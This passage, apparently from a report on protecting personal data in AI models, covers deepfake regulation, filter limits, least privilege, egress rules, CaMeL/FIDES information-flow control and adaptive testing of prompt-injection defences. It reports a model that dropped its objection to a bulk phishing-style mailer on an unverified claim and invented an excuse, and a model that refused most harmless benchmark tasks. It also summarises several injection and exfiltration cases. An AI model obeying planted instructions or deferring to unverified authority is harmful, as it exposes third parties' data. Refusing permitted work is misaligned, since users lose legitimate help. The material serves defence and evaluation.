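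Ofcom is investigating X rather than Grok's developer, which it found was outside its jurisdiction. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography. The law may therefore apply to an image because someone posted it on X, not because a filter allowed it.

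Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry on 17 February into the use of Europeans' personal data in the images. Data protection law suits cases involving people who aren't users, because a photo is the personal data of the person it shows, whoever uploads it. The European Commission opened a separate case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not announced a decision by early December.

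The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful, which could make a filter's quality a legal question.

An EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers must have adequate safeguards, such as software that detects abuse. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

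A second EU rule that took effect the same day requires providers of older systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Marking helps against deception, such as a fake photo that shows Paul at a party while he was on sick leave. It does much less for the victim of a fake sexual image, who is humiliated even if everyone knows the image is fake.

### Why the text does not reveal the purpose

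Stricter filters also refuse legitimate requests. An assistant may decline to give a student a professor's email address, although the professor published it on a university page so that students could get in touch. The student can find the page with a search engine, so the refusal protects nobody. If another assistant answers the same question, the refusal mainly affects people who give up after one attempt.

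Suppose two people type "Where does Paul's team train on Thursdays?" One wants to join the team, and the other is stalking Paul. A filter that receives only this sentence can treat them differently only by chance. If one such request in 1,000 comes from a stalker, the filter must either refuse 999 harmless people to stop one stalker or let all 1,000 requests through. A more capable guard model would have the same problem, since the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two people apart.

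### Context

The rest of the conversation sometimes supplies that information. If a user has just complained that a former partner blocked them, the filter should treat a request for that person's new gym as suspicious. But the user can start a new chat or invent a purpose, like the supposed wedding planner. Context therefore helps catch careless users, but a filter that relies on it can give the data to someone who lies well.

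Context about the data is harder to fake. A filter could take into account where the assistant found a detail and why someone published it. It could then pass on a work email address from a staff page but refuse to combine a person's home address, car and daily routine from separate sources. This would prevent many pointless refusals without having to judge the user. It would not stop someone from sending abuse to the work address, and it would work badly in some cases, such as when a plumber's business address is also their home.

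### Consent records for images

An operator could refuse to edit photos of real people unless it has a record of their consent. The EU ban requires "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Having the user tick a box that says "I have permission" doesn't meet this standard, because the person in the picture has to give the consent. Consent must also be specific, so a record for one image does not cover the next.

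Consent is easiest to check when users edit photos of themselves. The operator can compare the photo with a live picture from the user's camera, although an attacker may try to defeat this check by showing the camera a photo or video of the victim. A photographer would need the person in the photo to confirm their consent separately.

The opposite design, a register of people who object, works badly. Suppose ten million people register their faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each new photo would match about ten registered people by chance, so the filter would block almost every photo. People who have never used the service would also have to give it their faces in order to object, and the filter's decisions would reveal who had registered, as with the clinic's patient list.

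### Rate limits and identity checks

Limits on the number of requests make mass harvesting slower and more expensive without requiring the filter to judge anyone's purpose. Someone with many accounts can get around them, as in the attacks on memorisation filters. The limits also do little against small-scale misuse, because a stalker needs only one person's details and a single image can do lasting harm.

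Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, and they give investigators a name. SpaceX Super Intelligence says it acts against the accounts of people who try to make abusive images and notifies the police. This deters people more if they can't sign up anonymously. But a verified name doesn't show what a user intends to do, and a former partner who wants to misuse someone's data may be willing to sign up under their own name. Every honest user would also have to hand over proof of identity, which hackers could steal, as they reportedly did from Mercor.

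People who run a model on their own computers avoid all these checks. Lee and colleagues also tested a freely available version of Alibaba's Qwen model with its safety training removed. It refused no tasks unless a web page carried text meant to stop it.

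## What protects personal data when the filter fails?

An operator can design an AI assistant assuming that some attacks will get past its filters. An attack that gets through should reach little personal data and have no way to send it out. Ordinary code can enforce both limits with fixed rules, without detecting the attack. Ruth's employer could rebuild her office assistant this way, one change at a time. Each change stops some attacks and makes some tasks harder.

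### Less data to steal

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and sharing only the personal data a task needs. Suppose Ruth's mailbox holds 50,000 messages from the past ten years. If the assistant can open only the last 90 days of mail, an attack that gets past every filter can reach about 1,200 messages. The summary Ruth wants requires only Paul's messages about his return, perhaps 15. Ruth can choose the sender and the period before the model starts, and the code that fetches mail can block access to everything else. The model must not be able to widen the selection, because an injected instruction could cause it to do so.

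The restriction makes older information harder to find. If Ruth asks whether Paul has had a similar operation before, the assistant will miss a message from last year unless she extends the period. Minimisation also can't protect the 15 messages that remain, which contain the medical details.

### Permission checks before the search

Some assistants search with a service account, a login that can open everyone's files, and filter the results afterwards. This can leak other people's records, as in the hospital database. A safer assistant searches with Ruth's own permissions, so the finance director's mail never enters the results. This stops users from getting files they may not open and limits what an attacker can reach through a planted email during Ruth's session. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page about a ChatGPT security setting, states that connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override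 permissions in the system behind it.

Ruth's permissions are still wider than the assistant needs. She can forward mail and change personnel records, but a summary requires only reading. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the rights its task requires, so the assistant should have read-only access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

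With read-only access, the assistant can't file Paul's sick note for Ruth. It also can't count how many warehouse workers are off sick if she isn't allowed to open their records, even though the total might be harmless. These restrictions wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot opened only what the employee was allowed to open.

### Authority that code can verify

Users can also claim rights they do not have. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind while using AI coding tools. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some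 attackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, called the attack a security contest, or split a risky job across several sessions.

Much of this activity involved malware and stolen credentials, but one case involved a bulk mailer with tens of millions of contact records, including 20 million labelled as shoppers at BigBasket, an online grocer. The model objected that these people had never signed up to the mailer's own site, Tubely, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The mailer then claimed that they were former Tubely members. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection and added its own innocent explanation for the BigBasket label.

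The logs come from attackers careless enough to expose them, so they do not show how often a false claim works in general. But a model with access only to the conversation cannot check such a claim.

Ruth's assistant should therefore ignore any authority claimed in the conversation. If someone types "I'm head of personnel and Paul has agreed to this", the code that opens files should look up the signed-in account's role in the staff directory and Paul's agreement in the personnel system. The same check defeats a planted email that claims to come from Ruth's manager. It makes informal arrangements harder, because a colleague covering for Ruth has to wait until someone updates the directory. It also protects only records the employer controls, so it would not have stopped the bulk mailer, who already had the addresses.

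### The Rule of Two

Willison's three conditions for data theft suggest another limit, which Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns into a design rule. The security blog mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes Meta's reason, that prompt injection is "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Until models can reliably detect and refuse it, Meta wants agents to have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session", in the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces:

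- processing untrustworthy input;
- access to sensitive systems or private data;
- the ability to change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads mail from anyone, searches the inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties, as does Ruth's assistant. Her employer could split hers into two kinds of session. In one, the assistant reads her mail but can't search the web, load images or send anything. In the other, it searches the web and receives only what Ruth types. After reading the summary of Paul's news, Ruth opens a new search session and types "physiotherapists in Leeds". No email can influence that query, but Ruth now has to start the search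 herself.

Not every pair of properties is safe, although a diagram that Conffab reproduces labels them all "Safe". An assistant with no private data can still read a planted instruction and post a false statement about Paul. The split also works only if nothing carries over between sessions. If the assistant saves notes from the mail session and the web session reads them, private data, the attacker's text and a way to send data out are together again.

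### Closing the ways out

Egress control uses software to restrict where a system may send data. In Ruth's assistant, the application would load no images from outside the company and would preview generated pages without a network connection. Each tool could contact only one fixed service, and the mail tool could send only to colleagues. The rules should name exact services rather than whole domains, because Teams and Bing relayed the stolen data in the attacks on Copilot.

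Links need more care because Ruth may click one. The application could display only addresses copied exactly from a source, so that the model could not add Paul's diagnosis to one. An attacker could still plant several addresses and have the assistant reveal a fact by choosing which one to show, so the application may need to leave out links altogether in sensitive sessions.

These rules would have blocked the image requests in EchoLeak and SearchLeak even though the filters had failed. They also prevent Ruth from using the assistant to write to Paul's clinic or check a physiotherapist's opening hours on a live page. A permitted destination still receives whatever the assistant sends it, so the search company may learn where Paul lives.

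### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies this approach in a widely available product. OpenAI's help page lists what changes when someone turns it on:

- ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so search results may be old or missing.
- It may not show images in ordinary replies, and it can't retrieve any from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself, are unavailable.
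- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis.
- Users can't allow code in Canvas, the part of ChatGPT that previews generated pages, to use the network.

Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Lockdown Mode blocks outgoing requests "deterministically", or by fixed rules. Users can still upload files and generate images in this mode.

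The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the setting is available on all plans, but OpenAI says it is meant for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, not for everyone. People with personal accounts turn it on themselves and lose ChatGPT's finance and shopping features. They can also turn it off for a single chat when a task needs the web, but that chat then loses the protection.

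In a managed workspace, administrators assign the setting to staff, but it does not automatically disable connected apps. If Ruth's employer used ChatGPT with her mailbox connected, an administrator who left sending enabled would leave a way for data to leak by email. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any action that changes or sends something unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the effect. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data, but it can supply the data that an attacker wants. The setting also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

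OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting stops data from leaving, and Check Point found a way around it. Even when the setting works as intended, it blocks both a live search for physiotherapists and a theft of data. To allow the search and stop the theft, the software has to track where each piece of data came from.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the data arrives

Information-flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing in code where each label may go. CaMeL, a design from 2025, combines it with an idea that Willison had proposed two years earlier, which is to divide the work between two language models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. For Ruth's request,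 the program might contain these steps:

1. Fetch Paul's recent emails and store them as *emails*.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise *emails*, and store the result as *summary*.
3. Have the quarantined model find Paul's town in *emails*, and store it as *town*.
4. Search the web for "physiotherapists in" followed by *town*, and store the answer as *results*.
5. Show Ruth *summary* and *results*.

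If one of the emails contains a hidden command to forward Ruth's other mail, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards mail. But the hidden text can still affect the values the quarantined model returns. For example, it could cause the model to return Paul's diagnosis as *town*, and step 4 would then send the diagnosis to the search company.

CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two kinds of tag, one recording where the value came from and the other recording who may read it. Before each tool call, the software that runs the program checks these tags against a policy. The value of *town* came from mail that Ruth and Paul may read but the search company may not, so a strict policy stops step 4, even when *town* really is Leeds. Either Ruth has to approve the query, or her employer has to write an exception for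 town names.

Keeping secrets away from the model that reads untrusted text protects them better than marking the text as untrusted. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested injections that reframed a request for a secret, and they succeeded 21.2% of the time against an undefended model. Putting the untrusted text in a separate channel did not help, as the injections succeeded 38.8% of the time. They succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions. Splitting the work between models, as CaMeL does, stopped these attacks because the model that read the attacker's page never had access to the secret.

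### FIDES: how labels spread

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. When the software makes a new value z from x and y, it combines their labels:

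ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is a label and ⊔ combines two labels by keeping the stricter parts of both. The result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted, and only people who may read both may read it. Suppose Ruth and Paul may read Paul's email, while Ruth, Paul and the shift supervisor may read the staff rota. Only Ruth and Paul may then read a summary that draws on both.

Labels spread quickly through a conversation. Once a model has read one untrusted email, the software has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, because it can't determine which words the email influenced. To avoid this, FIDES stores any tool result with a stricter label than the conversation's in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable,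 but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label, and FIDES may block later actions.

The planning model can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from a list of 1,000 towns carries about ten bits. An operator may decide that such answers are too short to hold an injected instruction, and let them influence later steps. If *town* had to come from a list, it could not contain Paul's diagnosis in words, but an attacker could still use different towns as a code for different diagnoses.

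Before a tool runs, FIDES checks up to two rules:

- **Trusted action.** The decision to call the tool rests only on trusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires a trusted action for anything with lasting consequences. For tools that send data out, it accepts either a trusted action or a recipient who is permitted to read the data. If Ruth asks the assistant to send Paul's summary to the supervisor, who is not a permitted reader, the call still passes because Ruth is trusted and presumably means it. The same call fails if the planning model has already opened an untrusted email. Operators must also decide which parts of a call need to be trusted. For a message, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted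 text.

### What is guaranteed and what remains exposed

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a step to the program, though it can influence which existing branch runs. FIDES guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to a place the policy forbids. An attacker who can see which tools the assistant uses, and in what order, may still infer something about that data, and the guarantee does not cover timing. Both designs assume that the labels are correct and that the tools and the user are trustworthy, so they cannot stop Ruth from misusing Paul's data herself or protect against a compromised gateway such as LiteLLM.

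An injection can still distort the answer. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. The risk is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The program contained a legitimate step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site.

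FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. If the reply contained an image address with Paul's details in it, the application could leak them when it displayed the reply, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. The operator has to apply the policy for tool calls to replies as well, or keep the egress rules described above.

Mistakes in the software can undermine the guarantee too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two leaks in CaMeL. The first is that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason, although the unchanged value reveals just as much. The second arises because CaMeL reruns failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts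 can reveal all of it. To exploit these leaks, an attacker would have to influence the program, which CaMeL's planning model is meant to prevent.

That protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to a coordinator, a database reader and a messenger. They asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague named Julie, and planted an instruction in the database to email the summary to an outside address. The coordinator copied the summary and the planted instruction into its request to the messenger. The messenger treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

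Data can also lose its labels between sessions. *Flowsh* (2026), a version of information-flow control for agents that type commands into a computer, stores each file's label with the file, so the label survives a restart. That would address the Rule of Two's problem with saved notes.

### What the tests found

AgentDojo, a common benchmark, has 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and injections that try to divert the agent. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%, averaged over the four kinds of task. Adding the policy checks to the ordinary agent without hiding any data reduced its completion rate to 42%.

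CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, which has industrial maintenance tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Test | Model | Ordinary agents | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, several agents | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
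| AgentDojo, several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| AgentDojo, several agents | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its figures cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. Across five models, injections succeeded in an average of 12.9% of attempts against ordinary agents, 0.2% against CaMeL and none against multi-CaMeL.

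These tests separated the plan from the data but had no policy on where data could go, so they don't show how much such a policy reduces task completion. Garby and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of them without its policy checks and 37.5% with them.

They also built an agent called RANDORI, which practises its program in a simulated world before running it on real data. The planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. With its checks on, RANDORI completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions for paying a bill, and the attacker had replaced the file. Because there were so few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by around 20 percentage points. RANDORI also enforced only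 some of CaMeL's policies, which may have helped it.

Agents that operate a whole computer lose more performance, because the planning model can't see the screen and its plan must cover everything that might appear there. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, and their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

### Counting approvals as well as tasks

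Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to information-flow control. Many ordinary agents ask a person before doing anything with lasting consequences, so their completion rates include a lot of human help. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, a successor that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

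Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user can approve data instead of single actions. If an email lists ten jobs, Ruth can approve the email once, and the assistant can then do all ten. This helps security, because people who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading. However, an attacker can hide an instruction in an email as text that is invisible on Ruth's screen. If she approves the email, Prudentia treats that instruction as trusted. The approval screen would have to show her the complete text, and Kolluri and colleagues leave its design to future work.

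*APPA* (2026) works with ordinary agents and opens an isolated branch only when needed, so operators do not have to rebuild an assistant around two permanent models.

### Is the protection worth the loss?

An assistant is less useful if it needs approval for a search or can't act on an email. The GPT-5.5 results strengthen the objection. In the AgentDojo tests with several agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so there were none for CaMeL to prevent. Adding it reduced task completion by 13 percentage points.

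But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. Defences that depend on a model's judgement have done badly in such tests. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study whose attacks got past a combination of two trained defences every time and past 12 others with similar ease. Training a guard makes attacks harder, as it did for Shieldstral, but doesn't limit what an attacker can obtain after getting through. Labels and egress rules do limit this, if the software enforces them correctly.

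How much usefulness an assistant loses depends on its job. Costa and colleagues found that for 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks, a planner can choose the steps before reading any of the data. That is true of only 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the messaging tasks, since many of those require the agent to read something and follow the instructions in it. The steps for Ruth's request can be chosen in advance. Her employer could reasonably accept the slower search and the extra approvals for mail and personnel files, and let staff use an unrestricted assistant for work that involves no private data.

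## How can an operator show that a filter is good enough?

Most published tests of filters use attacks that the testers chose in advance. Suppose a supplier shows Ruth's employer that its filter caught 990 of 1,000 known malicious emails. The score helps the employer compare that filter with another tested on the same emails, but it is much less useful for predicting what will happen when someone sets out to rob the company.

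In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or tune the message, usually by trying a version, watching the result and changing it. The emails that arrive are therefore not a random sample of the supplier's collection, and the ten that the filter missed are a better guide to them than the 990 it caught. The supplier may also have trained the filter on the same public collection, in which case the score partly measures how well the filter memorised those emails.

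### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations measured how much adaptation matters by attacking 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Three changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three trained the model to resist attacks, and four were filter models. The other two relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the assistant makes the same tool calls both times.

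All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, and using the best attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. They calculated from a model's internals which changes of wording would help, trained an attacking model on its own successes, had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, and invited people to compete for prizes. They used the last two methods against the filters, with up to 800 queries per scenario for the rewriting method.

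The table gives results for an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
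| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores against the fixed attack. PIGuard also held up best against the adaptive attack, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many harmless tasks as it did without a filter. The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with any of seven defences or with none, so an operator who tested only that attack would have seen eight perfect scores. The adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

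With Llama 3.3 as the assistant's model, the attack beat the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON works, and in 95% when the attacker did. The adaptive attack also reached a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with a reported 2% for fixed attacks.

More than 500 people took part in the competition, and together they beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the program attempted, the people collectively beat all 29 and the program beat 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the program ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 beat 75%.

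These percentages count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so they don't mean that most malicious messages get through. In one of the human challenges, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At 0.4%, an attacker still has a 50% chance of at least one success in about 173 independent attempts.

Some conditions helped the attackers. The program received the filters' confidence scores, which a careful operator would hide. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, where the plan does not depend on the attacker's text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They still consider filters a useful but limited part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

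### Later tests

Other researchers have since found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though not always as wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

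The newest reply is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). By autumn 2026, fixed attacks rarely worked on leading models, and attacks carried over from a large human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, the researchers built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attempts so far, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The attacker tried to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. Because the tool was harmless, the test measured whether the model follows a stranger's instructions rather than whether it recognises danger.

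The results for one target, Gemini 4 Argon, depended on which model the attacking agents ran on and how many attempts they made. Agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Reporting only the first result would be accurate, but it would badly mislead readers about how well the target resists a stronger attacker.

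Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's outside filters for these runs, so the figures describe the models, not the complete products. In a smaller test with the filters on, a version of their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 queries each. A publicly available attack program succeeded in two.

Some evidence suggests that simple rules in ordinary code withstand adaptive attackers better than defences that rely on a model. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets into a chatbot's instructions and had an AI attacker try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds. None had failed completely after 25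 rounds, so a tester who stopped then would have judged them much more secure.

The perfect score is partly a result of how the test detected leaks. Deep and colleagues searched replies for the secrets as written, which is nearly what the filter did, so both would have missed a secret written in another form. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed permissions. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tested only one small model and one handmade attack, so a stronger attacker might still get through.

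### Setting up a sound test

Ruth's employer could run its own test on a copy of the office assistant. It first has to specify what the attacker knows about the filter, which of the assistant's responses they see, where they can plant text, and how many attempts they get. *Fair ASR* (2026) found that the success rates and ranking of jailbreaks vary substantially with the number of queries allowed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) found that attacks on 21 scenarios succeeded at most 1% of the time if only the attacker's first turn counted. A claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed. Another tester can check a more specific claim, such as "withstood 300 attempts per scenario by someone who knew the design and saw only the replies."

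The tester then fills the copied mailbox with invented employees. Each has a phone number, an address and a medical detail that exist nowhere else, so any of these that turns up where it shouldn't has leaked. Some of the invented people should be recognisable only from a description, like the forklift driver, because otherwise a filter that only looks for phone numbers could pass the test. The tester should search the output for exact copies of the invented details, undo common disguises, and have a person or a second model try to reconstruct each record.

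*AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, pairs each test with a copy that lacks the protected item. Comparing the two versions can reveal a side channel, as with the clinic's chatbot. If an attacker guesses that a record is present in 60% of the sessions that contain it and 50% of those that don't, the assistant is leaking information about whether the record is there.

The test should cover every route by which data can leave the system, including the reply on the screen, the addresses of links and images, tool calls, outgoing mail, previews, displayed reasoning and error messages. A test that examined only the words an employee could read would have missed EchoLeak. Recording all network traffic from the test copy is the surest way to catch a route that nobody thought of. The tester should search the logs too, since people other than the user can read them.

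An operator should count leaks per session. Suppose an attacker runs 100 sessions of 100 messages each, and three of the sessions leak a record once. The leak rate is 0.03% per message but 3% per session. The per-session rate is closer to what matters, because leaking a record once is enough to expose the person it describes.

The same report should give the false positives, measured with the same settings. A filter that refuses everything never leaks, but *AgentSecBench* records the loss of useful answers. Nasr and colleagues' results for PIGuard would look respectable if they did not include its performance on harmless tasks.

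Finally, the operator has to repeat the test after each change to the model, the filter, the instructions, the tools or the way the application displays replies. Results don't carry over reliably, even between filters with the same product name. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged every request that Xin and colleagues gave it, harmful or not, but in Nasr and colleagues' tests it stopped few attacks and barely affected harmless tasks. The two studies differed in other ways, so an operator can't use either result to predict how the filter will perform in its own installation.

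Researchers disagree about how many resources to assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware isn't secure in the way that encryption is. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues instead that a defender should make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, and that the defence need not be perfectly robust.

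For personal data, the second view seems workable, provided the operator calculates what an attack would cost. If a query costs two cents, 320 attempts cost $6.40. Someone who wanted a whole company's medical correspondence would readily pay that, so a test with this budget is the bare minimum. An attacker who can write to every employee for free can make even more attempts.

### What a test without leaks proves

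Suppose the employer runs 1,000 test sessions and finds no leak. If each session leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n sessions without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a filter leaks nothing in 1,000 test sessions, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, a test with no leaks would occur less than one time in 20. A service with a million sessions a day could still have about 3,000 leaks daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 sessions can't establish that. To lower the bound to one leak a day, the operator would need about three million sessions without a leak. A single leak among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

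The formula assumes independent sessions. If the tester wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the rewordings of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the results may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, for which the bound is 26%.

The bound also assumes that the test sessions come from the same mixture as the real ones. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption, because the bound describes an average over many sessions and the attacker chooses which session to run. If one odd format in a million gets past the filter, someone who finds it can use it every time. Kanwat's search program found a way past a trained guard for 47 of 50 harmful requests.

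An operator can still bound the risk from adaptive attackers by treating each whole campaign as one trial. If 20 independent testers each spend the full budget and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 14%, for attackers of similar skill and means. Deep and colleagues' 15,000 attacks came from six campaigns in which each attack built on earlier ones, so they count as six trials. Six campaigns without a leak give a bound of 39%, whereas 15,000 independent trials without a leak would have given 0.02%.

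The operator also cannot predict the result of a long attack campaign from a short one. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and an operator would have to run the longer test to find out how many.

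### What EU law expects

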